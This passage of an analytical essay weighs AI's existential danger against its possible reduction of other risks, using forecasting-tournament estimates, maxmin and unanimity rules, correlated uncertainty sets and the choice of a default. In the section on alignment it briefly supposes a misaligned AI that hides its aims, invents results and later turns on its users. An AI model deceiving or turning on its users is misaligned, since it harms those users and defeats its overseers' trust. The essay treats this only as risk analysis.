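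The figures have weaknesses. Only 13 nuclear specialists took part, and only seven specialists in biological risk answered the final survey on pathogens. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the worst pathogen questions out of the team debates because it feared that written arguments might help someone build a weapon. Wording can also affect the estimates. In the discussion below the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader points out that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but that it probably influenced the tournament's own participants less.

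The common model requires the background risk *if AI is rejected*, but the institute asked forecasters for something else. Williams notes that they gave all-things-considered estimates, which depend on what they assumed about future policy. The estimates presumably also include whatever effect they expected AI to have. Suppose a forecaster says 4% for nuclear war because she expects AI to halve a risk of 8%. Her background risk is then 8%, and someone who starts from 4% and subtracts AI's benefit will count that benefit twice. If she instead expects AI to make nuclear war more likely, her estimate will overstate the background risk.

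The risks have also changed since these people gave their answers. In his lecture *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) describes a falling risk from climate change and a rising risk of nuclear war after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The covid pandemic exposed weak institutions but also led to better ways of developing vaccines.

### How much would AI have to remove?

Each set of estimates comes with its own figure for the AI danger, so we can ask what offset would make proceeding as safe as rejecting if AI brought no other benefit. The answer follows from the formula for the break-even danger, solved for $r$:

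$$r = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}.$$

| Estimates | Background risk | AI danger | Share of background risk that AI must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 5.7% | 2.1% | 36% |
| Specialists, catastrophe | 11.5% | 12% | more than all of it |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.09% | 0.38% | more than all of it |
| Specialists, extinction | 1.6% | 3% | more than all of it |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 9% | 10% | more than all of it |

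In four of the five sets of estimates, AI could not offset its own risk by reducing other risks, even if it eliminated all of them. This result is stronger than the one from the common example, and it doesn't depend on maxmin, because each row uses a single best guess for each quantity.

The third row is the least reliable. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%, about twice the sum of their figures for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up, but some of the gap may come from dangers that the questions didn't cover. If the whole gap came from such dangers, the background risk would be about 0.6%, and AI would have to remove about 61% of it.

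The AI figures may also be too low for a regulator who wants to know the danger if someone builds very advanced AI, because they include the possibility that nobody builds it this century. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, assuming AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Without that assumption, the same people had put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225%.

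If AI's benefits were guaranteed, its reduction of other risks would matter a great deal, even where that reduction could not justify AI's danger by itself. On Ord's figures, an AI that removed all the background risk would need to improve life by only about 1.4% to be worth having, compared with 11% for an AI that removed none of it.

### The case for a large offset

McAleese gives the clearest argument that AI would lower most other risks. He argues that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals are good for humanity, could protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, or help people settle in space so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. It could also help us manage the arrival of synthetic biology and nanotechnology. If these technologies one day let almost anyone cause a catastrophe, survival might require universal surveillance or much better cooperation, and McAleese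 doubts that humanity could manage this alone.

Much of the argument rests on defining an aligned system as one that isn't a danger and a superintelligence as one capable enough to remove the dangers that remain. These definitions describe what a sufficiently good and powerful system could do, but a regulator can't use them to tell whether a particular system meets them. A model might be excellent at biology but useless at preventing wars, or its owners might have no interest in using it to protect anyone else.

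McAleese argues that the familiar dangers are too small to justify much risk from AI. On Ord's figures, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters together pose a risk of about 0.3% a century, so an AI that ended them all could justify only about that much risk from AI itself. The strongest argument for AI is therefore that it would protect us from technologies that don't exist yet.

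Unforeseen dangers and Ord's further group of human-made dangers account for roughly three fifths of his background risk, which makes it very hard to establish that AI offsets its own risk by reducing others. We can imagine testing whether AI speeds up vaccine design, but no test could show that it lowers a risk nobody has identified. Intelligence may well be useful against almost any threat, but it is equally useful for creating threats.

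McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022, when he was writing, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That would have outweighed the benefit even if it had removed all of the 9% background risk. He excludes speeding up AI from the actions he calls robustly positive, meaning very likely to help across a wide range of scenarios, and he warns that slowing it down could also do net harm. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reached a similar view with its own simple model, in which the effect of faster AI progress on the risk of human extinction is "very unclear".

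### Pathogens

The best evidence that technology can lower a catastrophic risk comes from disease. According to Williams, teams in the tournament usually put the historical chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at about 0.3% a year. Several noted that the chance by 2100 would be 20% to 24% if nothing changed, but the median superforecaster said 3.6% and the median specialist 8.1%. Most forecasters adjusted the historical rate downwards, most often citing modern medicine and other technologies for responding to outbreaks.

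The gap implies a reduction of about 60% to 85%, which would be a large offset. But it reflects people's expectations, and it includes the effects of everything from antibiotics to better hygiene. AI's share of the reduction could be large or close to zero. A regulator can credit AI only with what it would add to the progress medicine would make without it.

The same knowledge can help people make pathogens. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous organisms easier to synthesise or modify, and several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defence. Others doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they could not target.

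Whether AI reduces the total risk from disease depends on the relative size of the two dangers. Suppose it halves the risk from natural pathogens and raises the risk from engineered ones by a quarter. On the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe, the natural risk falls from 1% to 0.5% and the engineered risk rises from 0.8% to 1%. The total falls from 1.8% to 1.5%, an offset of about 17%. On the specialists' figures, the natural risk falls from 0.85% to about 0.43%, but the engineered risk rises from 3% to 3.75%. The total rises from 3.85% to about 4.18%, an offset of about −8%. Two regulators who agree about how AI changes each risk could therefore disagree about whether it reduces the total.

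The specialists think engineered pathogens are a hundred times as likely as natural ones to cause human extinction. If so, a 1% increase in the engineered risk would offset the benefit of eliminating the natural risk entirely.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical biology laboratory with or without help from AI. Of those with AI, 5.2% reached the main endpoint, compared with 6.6% of those without. This is evidence against the idea that AI immediately turns beginners into capable laboratory workers, and it is better evidence than a model's score on a written test.

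However, the percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a standard calculation can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate or cut it to almost nothing. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may be the more dangerous users, or about later models. Someone who follows maxmin needs an upper limit on how much AI could help an attacker, and a finding of no significant difference doesn't provide a tight one.

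Forecasting studies have the opposite weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk covers the outcome a regulator cares about and the safeguards that might prevent it, but it records only people's expectations. Neither method can yet trace the whole path from an AI's helpful answer to a global epidemic, and it isn't obvious what ethical experiment could.

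### War and computer attacks

Nuclear weapons make up about two thirds of the background risk of catastrophe on both groups' figures. If AI eliminated the risk from pathogens and left nuclear war as likely as before, the offset would be about 30%, which is less than the 36% needed in the one row of the table where an offset could be enough. If AI also raised the risk of nuclear war from the superforecasters' estimate of 4% to 5.7%, the increase would cancel the gain.

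It is uncertain whether AI raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this among the open questions that forecasters raised. Many of the forecasters based their estimates partly on near misses, such as false alarms during the Cold War. Software that interprets warning data more reliably might prevent a false alarm from starting a war, but software that leaves leaders less time to think might make such a war more likely.

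We also lack a baseline for measuring any improvement. Forecasters started from zero, one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, depending on how they counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One team noted that this choice could change an estimate tenfold or more. The specialists' estimate for nuclear catastrophe is twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction is about seven times as high. The institute suggests that the groups disagree mainly about nuclear winter, the collapse in temperature that might follow when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun.

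Computer security seems easier to study, because researchers can give a model a test network and see whether it breaks in. Tests of this kind, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations in 2026, can show that a model is able to carry out certain attacks, which is a good reason to take an unfavourable offset seriously. But defenders can use the same model to find and repair the faults first, and a test of attack skill doesn't measure how quickly they would do so. Counting the faults that AI has repaired doesn't show whether enough remain for a determined attacker. Neither kind of evidence shows whether a successful break-in would lead to a catastrophe on the scale that the common model describes.

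The regulator can probably put the lowest offset above zero for natural pathogens alone, and perhaps for asteroids, where the risk is tiny to begin with. But engineered pathogens and nuclear war make up most of the total risk, and the evidence doesn't rule out that AI would make them worse. A credible range for the offset of a powerful general-purpose system therefore includes zero and some negative values. This is a judgement based on weak evidence, and good data on defensive uses could change it.

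### How much danger would a ban remove?

The case for proceeding may still rest on leakage, which reversed the verdict in the common example once it exceeded about 23%. With the tournament's figures for catastrophe, that threshold rises to about 44% for the superforecasters and 81% for the specialists, assuming AI removes a fifth of the background risk and brings no other benefit. If AI might remove none of the background risk, rejecting is at least as good as proceeding at any level of leakage, and the two options tie only when a ban removes none of the danger.

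The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones, which anyone can download and run, roughly indicates how long a ban on a closed system could remain effective, but it doesn't directly measure leakage. Suppose an open model matches the banned system a year after the ban begins. If the danger is spread evenly over the ten years from the start of the ban, the ban avoids a tenth of it and leakage is 90%. If the danger comes all at once when the first such system appears, the ban only postpones it, and leakage is 100% unless people use the year to prepare. A short lag makes high leakage credible, but the regulator also needs to know what would happen during the delay.

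Companies' own promises may not hold back rivals either. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to relax its commitments when competitors proceed. If several developers adopt such a clause, a single firm that refuses to stop could release all the others from their promises. A regulator who restrains only one company should then expect high leakage. Restraining all of them together would keep the clauses from taking effect, and leakage might be quite low.

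Leakage from a ban may also grow over time. McAleese points out that as computing power gets cheaper, more organisations will be able to afford a superintelligence. In the worst case he considers, anyone could make one on a personal computer. A ban that removes most of the danger for ten years might therefore remove very little over fifty.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would object to most of the arithmetic above. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not act on probabilities that nobody can justify to the people burdened by the resulting policies, though they don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise.

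They consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic. She could appeal to past cases, as car insurers do when they set prices, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. She could appeal to a well-tested theory. This works for asteroids, because physicists can count the small impacts and extrapolate to the large ones, but we have no comparable theory of technology and politics. Otherwise she can only appeal to her own judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. A quarter of the AI specialists in the tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

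Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's track record, which would normally help us decide whom to believe, can't do so here. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The second exaggerates remote dangers enormously, yet her mistakes affect only a few forecasts and barely affect her score on each. To be confident of telling which forecaster is better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

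They nevertheless suggest that if we trust anyone, we should trust the forecasting experts over the AI experts. Later evidence weakens this advice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 tournament questions that had known answers and finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The superforecasters did worse on AI progress, giving an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four benchmarks, while the specialists gave 24.6%. Accuracy on these short-run questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views about long-run risk. So a regulator has no good reason to drop either group's figures from the admissible set.

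Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the danger. In a footnote, they explain that those who want the state to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers. That seems a reasonable principle about who owes the public an explanation, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

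Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to estimates of AI risk apply at least as strongly to claims that AI would offset its dangers by reducing other risks. To estimate an offset, one needs the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened and the amount by which a new technology would change it. There are no suitable past cases for estimating either, except for a few physical dangers such as asteroids. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI is likely to *increase* existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. A reader commenting on the article asks how they can be so confident, given what they have said about uncertainty. If claims about AI's dangers and claims about its offsets must meet the same standard of evidence, the reader has a point. Narayanan and Kapoor can still oppose restrictions because the state hasn't justified them, since that argument doesn't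 depend on offsets.

They would prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader replies that the policies should also do good if the risk is high, which seems obvious.

If a regulator uses maxmin and accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that no estimate is reliable, she has little ground for excluding a danger of 25% or an offset below zero. Her admissible set gets wider, the worst case of proceeding gets worse, and she becomes more inclined to ban AI, which is the policy Narayanan and Kapoor most want to avoid.

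## When danger and benefit depend on the same facts

In the common example, maxmin rejects AI because proceeding could be worth as little as 0.684. That figure combines the highest danger with no benefit and the smallest offset. Each value is admissible by itself, but together they describe an AI that is capable enough to have a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation and yet would otherwise improve nobody's life and protect people only a little. If no such system could exist, the regulator has rejected AI because of an impossible case.

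### Ranges and combinations

A product set allows every value of one uncertain quantity to occur with every value of the others. A joint set leaves out some combinations because the quantities depend on one another. With two quantities, a product set is a rectangle, and a joint set might be a thin diagonal strip between two opposite corners. Both cover the same range of each quantity, but the strip misses the other two corners.

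Product sets are easy to use. In many problems they reduce all the uncertainty to a single worst-case scenario, as *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) notes. But they ignore correlation and generally give overly cautious results, according to *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a work on the strength of structures.

*The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two shops. Each will want between 0 and 1 unit of a product, and delivery costs 300 per unit. The supplier must fix its shipments before it knows the demand, and they must be large enough to meet any demand that could arise. If any combination of demands is possible, it has to send a full unit to each shop, at a cost of 600. If it knows that the second shop always wants at least half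 a unit more than the first, it can send the first shop only half a unit, and the cost falls to 450. But a real link between the demands doesn't always change the worst case. If the supplier knows only that the shops will never want more than 1.5 units between them, it still pays 600, because either shop might want a full unit.

In the common example, a link could easily change the verdict. With the background risk at 0.30, rejecting AI is better in only a small corner of the product set, containing fewer than one combination in 5,000 if the values are spread evenly over their ranges. The corner's size doesn't affect the maxmin verdict, but a link that excluded the corner would reverse it.

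### If power drives both

Jones thinks AI's gains and dangers are correlated. He writes that AI seems most likely to threaten our existence in the world where it raises living standards enormously. He gives no data for this, and in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article he says more cautiously that the two worlds "may be" the same. Ord similarly argues in *The Precipice* that if people can build an AI that far surpasses them in every domain, they face a greater risk from misaligned AI but could also achieve a more valuable future.

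Suppose, then, that only the power of the AI is uncertain. A weak AI has a danger of 0.01, a benefit of 0.05 and an offset of 0.2. A powerful one has a danger of 0.10, a benefit of 0.5 and an offset of 0.8. With the background risk at 0.30, their values are

$$\text{weak: } 0.99 \times 0.76 \times 1.05 \approx 0.79 \qquad \text{powerful: } 0.90 \times 0.94 \times 1.5 \approx 1.27.$$

Rejecting is worth 0.70, so maxmin favours proceeding. This result doesn't require the link, because if AI is sure to bring a benefit of at least 0.05, even the worst corner of the product set is worth about 0.718, which also beats rejecting. Assuming that the weak AI brings no benefit isolates the effect of the link. The weak AI is then worth $0.99 \times 0.76 \approx 0.752$. The three ranges are now the same as in the common example, where maxmin rejected, but with the link it proceeds.

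This result could fail in two ways. If the weak AI also removed none of the background risk, it would be worth 0.693, and maxmin would reject it because it would add a little danger and bring no benefit. A guaranteed benefit of about 1% would be enough to prevent that, whereas over the product set the regulator would need 11%. The result could also fail for systems of intermediate power. It holds if danger, benefit and offset all rise together, but if danger reaches 10% while the other two have barely risen, the regulator again faces a worst case close to that of the product set.

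The link between danger and benefit also matters in Jones's growth model, where the planner runs the AI only if yearly growth is more than about six times the yearly risk of extinction. Suppose growth might be 10% or 20% and the risk 1% or 2%. If any pairing is possible, the worst is 10% growth with a 2% risk. Growth is then only five times the risk, so a planner who follows maxmin never runs the AI. If faster growth always comes with the higher risk, growth is ten times the risk in both cases, and she should run it.

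### If alignment drives both

An AI's alignment could also determine both its danger and its benefit. A badly aligned system is dangerous, and it may also fail to deliver the cures and protection people hoped for. In the bad case, the danger is 0.10, the benefit 0 and the offset 0.2. In the good case, the danger is 0.01, the benefit 0.5 and the offset 0.8.

| What is uncertain | Less valuable system | More valuable system | Maxmin |
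|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Weak: 0.752 | Powerful: 1.27 | Proceed |
| Alignment | Badly aligned: 0.684 | Well aligned: 1.40 | Reject |

In both rows, the danger, benefit and offset have the same ranges as in the common example. So a regulator who knows only these ranges cannot tell which verdict maxmin supports, however carefully she has estimated them.

A Bayesian who gives the two systems in each row an even chance would proceed in both cases. Proceeding is worth about 1.01 on average if power is uncertain and 1.04 if alignment is uncertain. The link that makes maxmin reject AI also makes AI slightly more attractive on average, because a large benefit is worth most when people are likely to survive to enjoy it.

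### Which link is better supported?

The best evidence for the power link is that the same skills in biology and computer security serve both attack and defence. This makes it hard to believe that an AI could be strong enough to cause a catastrophe but too weak to do anything useful. But this evidence concerns what an AI could do, while $b$ and $r$ measure what it actually does for people. A powerful system might improve few lives because its owners keep it to themselves, or because nobody can trust it with anything important.

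The alignment link also rests on argument, and it depends on how the AI fails. In the common model, the benefit is the gain if no catastrophe occurs, so bad alignment lowers it only by making AI less useful in a world that survives. A system that ignores instructions and invents results would be less useful, but people might switch it off before it did much damage. A system that hides its aims might be an excellent research assistant until it turned on its users, so it would be both dangerous and useful. The bad case requires a failure that spoils the benefits but doesn't lead people to withdraw the system. That seems possible, especially if companies in a race keep running systems they know to be unreliable, but not every misaligned system would fail this way.

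Power and alignment can both be uncertain. A weak AI is then worth 0.752, a powerful and well-aligned one 1.40, and a powerful but badly aligned one could be worth 0.684. The worst case, in which AI is very dangerous and brings little benefit, is now believable because a very dangerous AI could be too untrustworthy to be useful, even though it sounds absurd for one to be too weak to be useful. A regulator who uses maxmin and cannot rule out the alignment story must therefore reject AI, however plausible she finds Jones's.

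*Robust limit analysis theory* describes a "budget" set, which allows only a limited number of quantities to reach their extremes together. Such a set suits quantities that go wrong for separate reasons. If at most two of the danger, benefit and offset can be at their worst while the third stays in the middle of its range, proceeding is worth at least 0.718, and maxmin favours it. But bad alignment alone could push all three to their worst values, so a budget set may not suit this case.

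A better reply is that the alignment case favours rejecting by very little. The bad system is worse than rejecting by 0.016, while the good one is better by almost 0.70. If the evidence guaranteed at least a 2.3% chance of getting the good system instead of the bad one, proceeding would be at least as good as rejecting. That threshold rises to about 9% if the bad system removes none of the background risk, and to 12% if it adds a tenth to that risk. These thresholds are low, but someone who believes that nobody knows how to align a powerful AI may doubt that the evidence guarantees even that much.

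Jones's word "correlated" is also too weak to exclude the bad corner from a joint set, because even a strong correlation only makes that corner improbable. A correlation of 0.9 therefore helps the regulator only if she can put bounds on how probable the combinations are, not just say which are possible.

### When nobody knows the link

Researchers on imprecise probability, who work with sets of probabilities instead of single ones, have asked what follows when the link between two uncertain quantities is unknown. *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 1999) uses two urns of ten balls each. The first holds five red balls, two white and three of unknown colour. The second holds three red, three white and four of unknown colour. You draw one ball from each.

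The contents of the urns may be linked. If the draws are independent and you know of no such link, the chance of a white ball from the first urn and a red one from the second is anywhere from 0.06 to 0.35. If you learn that all seven unknown balls are the same colour, the range shrinks to between 0.14 and 0.15. You have learned nothing new about either urn separately, but you can now rule out two of the four extreme combinations. According to Couso and colleagues, keeping every combination is appropriate when you know of no relationship that would exclude any, and this is the best defence of the product set. A regulator can use it without believing that AI is both dangerous and useless, as long as she accepts that she has no grounds for ruling that out.

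The draws may be linked too, for instance if someone numbers the balls and takes the same number from each urn. If the draws are independent, the chance of drawing two balls of the same colour is between 0.38 and 0.62. If you know nothing about how the draws are related, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

The common model leaves out this second kind of link by treating the AI catastrophe and the background catastrophe as independent. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, objects to assuming independence by default. When an analyst cannot defend any particular dependence, Iskandar recommends calculating the highest and lowest results compatible with the separate probabilities. In the bad alignment case, the world escapes the AI danger with probability 0.90 and the remaining background risk with probability 0.76. If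 the two catastrophes never coincide, the chance of one or the other is $0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34$, and proceeding is worth 0.66. If AI would destroy only worlds that something else would destroy anyway, proceeding is worth 0.76. Maxmin uses 0.66, so the case for rejecting is a little stronger than under independence. The power case hardly changes, because the weak AI is still worth at least 0.75.

Iskandar's own example is about inspecting imported animals for disease. Across eleven assumptions about dependence, the highest admissible probability of losing more than 3 million ranged from 46% to 53%, while the lowest was always zero. Iskandar calls the effect of dependence material, but most of the uncertainty in that example was present even when the inputs were independent. Dependence matters more in the AI example because the two worst cases, 0.684 and 0.752, happen to fall on either side of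 0.70.

Not knowing how the danger, the benefit and the offset are linked also does much less harm to someone who knows the odds for each one separately. Suppose each is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom of its range. Proceeding is then worth between 0.98 and 1.04 on average, however the three are linked, and maxmin favours it.

New evidence is harder to use, however. The regulator in this example begins with an average danger of 5.5%, then learns from a medical trial that the benefit will be high. If power drives both danger and benefit, the danger is now 10%, but if alignment drives both, it is 1%. Because she doesn't know which one does, accurate evidence has left her with a range of 1% to 10% instead of a single estimate. This effect is known as dilation, and Couso and colleagues also find it in their urns.

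People seem to treat not knowing how two things are linked as a separate kind of ambiguity. Epstein and Halevy (2017), in *Ambiguous Correlation*, showed people two urns, each with two balls that might be red or black. They could bet on the colour of one ball or on whether balls from the two urns would match. In one group, 35 of 129 people made choices that no single set of probabilities fits, 25 of them by avoiding bets on the relation between the urns. With a different method, 43 of 74 people made such choices, again 25 of them by avoiding those bets. The remaining 10 and 18 people preferred to bet on the relation, so the aversion is common but far from universal.

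Epstein and Halevy also explain why a wide range of values can hide an assumption about the link. If you are sure that both urns have the same mix and that the draws are otherwise independent, the chance of a match is $x^2 + (1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the share of red balls. This is never below one half, however little you know about $x$. A regulator is in a similar position if they allow for a wide range of dangers but are certain that power alone determines both danger and benefit.

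She could learn more about the link by asking forecasters for conditional estimates. Iskandar notes that methods for eliciting expert judgement in health economics tend to concentrate on one quantity at a time, and that methods for eliciting dependence are underdeveloped. She could ask a forecaster who puts the AI danger at 5% what figure they would give if they learned that AI was about to double life expectancy, and what figure they would give if they learned that it would bring almost no benefit. A higher figure after the good news would favour Jones's link, and a higher figure after the bad news would favour the alignment link.

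## Comparing worst cases or comparing scenario by scenario

Even if forecasters could tell the regulator which combinations of danger, benefit and offset to keep, she would still have to decide how to compare the two options across these combinations, or scenarios. Maxmin compares the lowest value of proceeding with the lowest value of rejecting, which may come from different scenarios. The unanimity rule compares the options within each scenario and ranks one above the other only if that option does better in every scenario.

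### An example with two scenarios

Suppose the evidence leaves only two scenarios, and AI brings no benefit in either. In the first, the danger from AI is 0.10, the background risk is 0.05 and the offset is 0.2. In the second, AI is safer but the world is more dangerous, with a danger from AI of 0.01, a background risk of 0.30 and an offset of 0.8.

| Scenario | Proceed | Reject | Advantage of proceeding |
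|---|---|---|---|
| Safe world, dangerous AI | 0.864 | 0.95 | −0.086 |
| Dangerous world, safe AI | 0.931 | 0.70 | +0.231 |

Maxmin favours proceeding because its worst-case value is 0.864, compared with 0.70 for rejecting. But the worst case for proceeding is in the safe world and the worst case for rejecting is in the dangerous one, and the regulator is in only one of these worlds. She ought to reject if it is the safe one and proceed if it is the dangerous one, so the unanimity rule does not rank the two options.

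Proceeding guarantees the regulator at least 0.864 whichever world she is in, while rejecting guarantees only 0.70. Maxmin compares these two guarantees, which is the right comparison if she wants to guarantee as much as she can, but to avoid choosing the worse option she needs to compare the options world by world.

### The common example again

In the full common example, the advantage of proceeding in a given scenario is

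$$D = (1-p)(1-(1-r)q)(1+b) - (1-q).$$

The value of proceeding minus the value of rejecting is lowest when the danger is 0.10, the benefit 0, the offset 0.2 and the background risk 0.05. Proceeding is then worth 0.864 and rejecting 0.95, a difference of −0.086. The difference is highest when the danger is 0.01, the benefit 0.5, the offset 0.8 and the background risk 0.30. Proceeding is then worth 1.396 and rejecting 0.70, a difference of +0.696. Because the difference can be negative or positive, unanimity ranks neither option above the other.

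The background risk has opposite effects in the two comparisons. A high background risk makes both options worse, so maxmin uses its highest value, 0.30, and compares 0.684 for proceeding with 0.70 for rejecting. But if we hold the other three quantities at their least favourable values, the advantage of proceeding is $-0.10 + 0.28q$, which rises with the background risk $q$. Rejecting AI is therefore most clearly right when the world would otherwise be fairly safe. That scenario doesn't affect the maxmin comparison, because neither option is at its worst there. Under maxmin, rejecting has an advantage of only 0.016, but the true advantage could be more than five times as large.

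In some scenarios, a higher background risk weakens the case for proceeding with AI. If the danger is 0.01, the benefit 0.5 and the offset only 0.2, the advantage of proceeding falls from 0.476 to 0.429 as the background risk rises from 0.05 to 0.30. Here AI makes life much better but barely safer, so a catastrophe from another source would destroy more value.

Maxmin switches to proceeding if new evidence rules out any danger above 5%. Yet if the danger is 5%, the background risk is 5%, the benefit is 0 and the offset is 0.2, proceeding is worth 0.912 and rejecting is worth 0.95, so AI still makes things worse by 0.038. A regulator who approves the system on maxmin grounds therefore can't claim that every credible scenario supports her decision. That would be true only if the highest admissible danger were about 1% or less, whereas maxmin allows up to 7.9%. For every scenario to support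 rejecting the system, the *lowest* admissible danger would have to be above about 50%.

The two rules can't favour opposite options. If proceeding is better than rejecting in every scenario, then rejecting is worth less even in the scenario where proceeding does worst. The lowest value of rejecting is therefore below the lowest value of proceeding, so maxmin also favours proceeding.

### Declining to rank

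A rule that often leaves options unranked needs to be supplemented with a way to choose between them. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), the economist Bewley starts from a version of Savage's axioms and drops completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options. He shows that someone who meets the remaining conditions has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prefers an option only if it has the higher expected utility under all of them, which is the unanimity rule. He then adds an assumption, which he calls inertia, that a person stays with the status quo unless she prefers the alternative.

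Bewley wanted to explain ordinary facts about economic life, such as why people who disagree about the odds so rarely bet with each other. On his theory, each person refuses any bet that looks bad under even one of the probabilities she takes seriously. The theory also allows two people with the same evidence and values to choose differently and keep to their choices. If one country has licensed an AI system and another has banned it, both may hold the same admissible set, and neither has a reason to change its policy.

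Other theorists specify which options a person may choose without referring to the status quo. Maximality, a rule associated with the statistician Peter Walley, permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected utility under every member of the admissible set. E-admissibility, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one member.

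With two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. If rejecting doesn't beat proceeding under every member of the set, then proceeding does at least as well under some member, which makes it the best or equal best option under that member. The rules can disagree when there are three options. Suppose you can bet on black from Ellsberg's unknown urn, bet on red from it, or take a sure payment of 40, and a winning bet pays 100. Whatever the mix of balls, one of the bets has an expected payoff of at least 50, so the sure payment is never the best choice and E-admissibility forbids it. But neither bet has an expected payoff above 40 under every mix, so maximality permits the sure payment. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, treats this as the main fault of maximality, though he thinks the rule may still be preferable on balance. Its attraction is that it never requires a preference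 between options that the evidence leaves unranked.

In the common example, both rules permit the regulator to proceed and also permit her to reject. This is a stronger claim than that the options are unranked, because someone could accept that they are unranked and still deny that she may choose either. Bewley does this in effect when he tells her to keep to the status quo. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people who cannot rank their options, and they want to revise it so that it does.

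Having no ranking also differs from being indifferent. An indifferent regulator would favour AI after any small improvement to it. Bewley mentions a test of this sort, in which we offer someone a small bribe to reverse her choice. Suppose AI also brought a minor convenience worth 0.01 in every scenario. The advantage of proceeding would then run from −0.076 to +0.706, so the regulator would still have no ranking. The convenience would have to be worth more than 0.086 for unanimity to favour AI.

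### Which option is the default?

Under inertia, the regulator's decision depends on what counts as the status quo, even if the numbers stay the same. If the status quo is a world without the system, she must reject the system, because proceeding would be worse in some scenarios. If it is continued development, she must let the work go on, because stopping would also be worse in some scenarios.

Bewley's definition of the starting point supports both sides. He defines it as what a person already plans to do, so turning down a new option means carrying on with earlier plans. AI companies have hired staff and built data centres to develop more capable systems, and investors and customers have made plans that depend on them. For these people, a ban is the new option. In most countries, an activity is also lawful until someone restricts it. Narayanan and Kapoor took this side when they argued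 that a state that restricts freedom must justify its numbers.

On the other hand, this particular system does not exist yet, or nobody outside the company is using it. Most of the people it might kill have made no plans that depend on it and have not agreed to the risk. Governments already keep new medicines off the market until their makers produce evidence of safety. Häggström assumes the same default when he demands that developers show the risk is small before they deploy a system.

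Which side is right may depend on what the regulator is deciding. If she is considering one new system, the natural starting point seems to be a world without it, because that is the world she lives in. If she is considering whether to halt the whole field, the natural starting point is that research continues. But the field consists of individual systems, so a company could choose whichever description suited it. The starting point also changes. In one version of Bewley's theory, whatever a person chooses becomes her new starting point, so a regulator who had approved a system would need unanimous evidence to withdraw it.

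Bewley argues only that inertia is consistent with rationality. He says it "is not a consequence of rationality", and he doesn't claim that the status quo is likely to be better. Even the claim of consistency is doubtful for AI. One of his versions of inertia covers options that take a person completely by surprise, and AI has not taken governments by surprise. Another covers options she expected. He proves that this version fits with sensible planning if the new choices are independent of everything else that matters to her, and he thinks some assumption of this kind is probably needed. But a decision about AI is not independent in this way, because AI could change the risk of pandemics and wars. For his loosest version, he offers what he calls a plausible story about a sensible person who cannot plan for everything. He also gives an example where this goes wrong, in which a borrower ignores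 a small chance of being offered insurance later and ends up with a plan she could have improved under every probability she considered possible.

Inertia keeps people from constantly changing their minds and from being led in circles by a series of offers. These are good reasons for a household to leave its savings where they are, but they seem too weak to decide whether to accept a danger to everyone. A regulator who relies on the status quo should defend that choice on other grounds, such as consent or the burden of proof.

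### The difference one makes

People who want to do good often ask what difference their action will make compared with doing nothing. A cautious person may then judge an action by the worst difference it could make. If doing nothing means rejecting AI, rejecting makes a difference of 0 and proceeding makes a difference of −0.086 at worst, so she rejects. If doing nothing means letting development continue, rejecting could make things worse by as much as 0.696, so she proceeds. With two options, this rule always gives the same verdict as inertia, because the worst difference is positive only when the alternative is better than doing nothing in every scenario.

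It can therefore give a different answer from maxmin. When the highest danger is 5%, maxmin favours proceeding. A regulator who considers the worst difference she could make, and who treats rejecting as doing nothing, still rejects because of the scenario in which AI makes things worse by 0.038.

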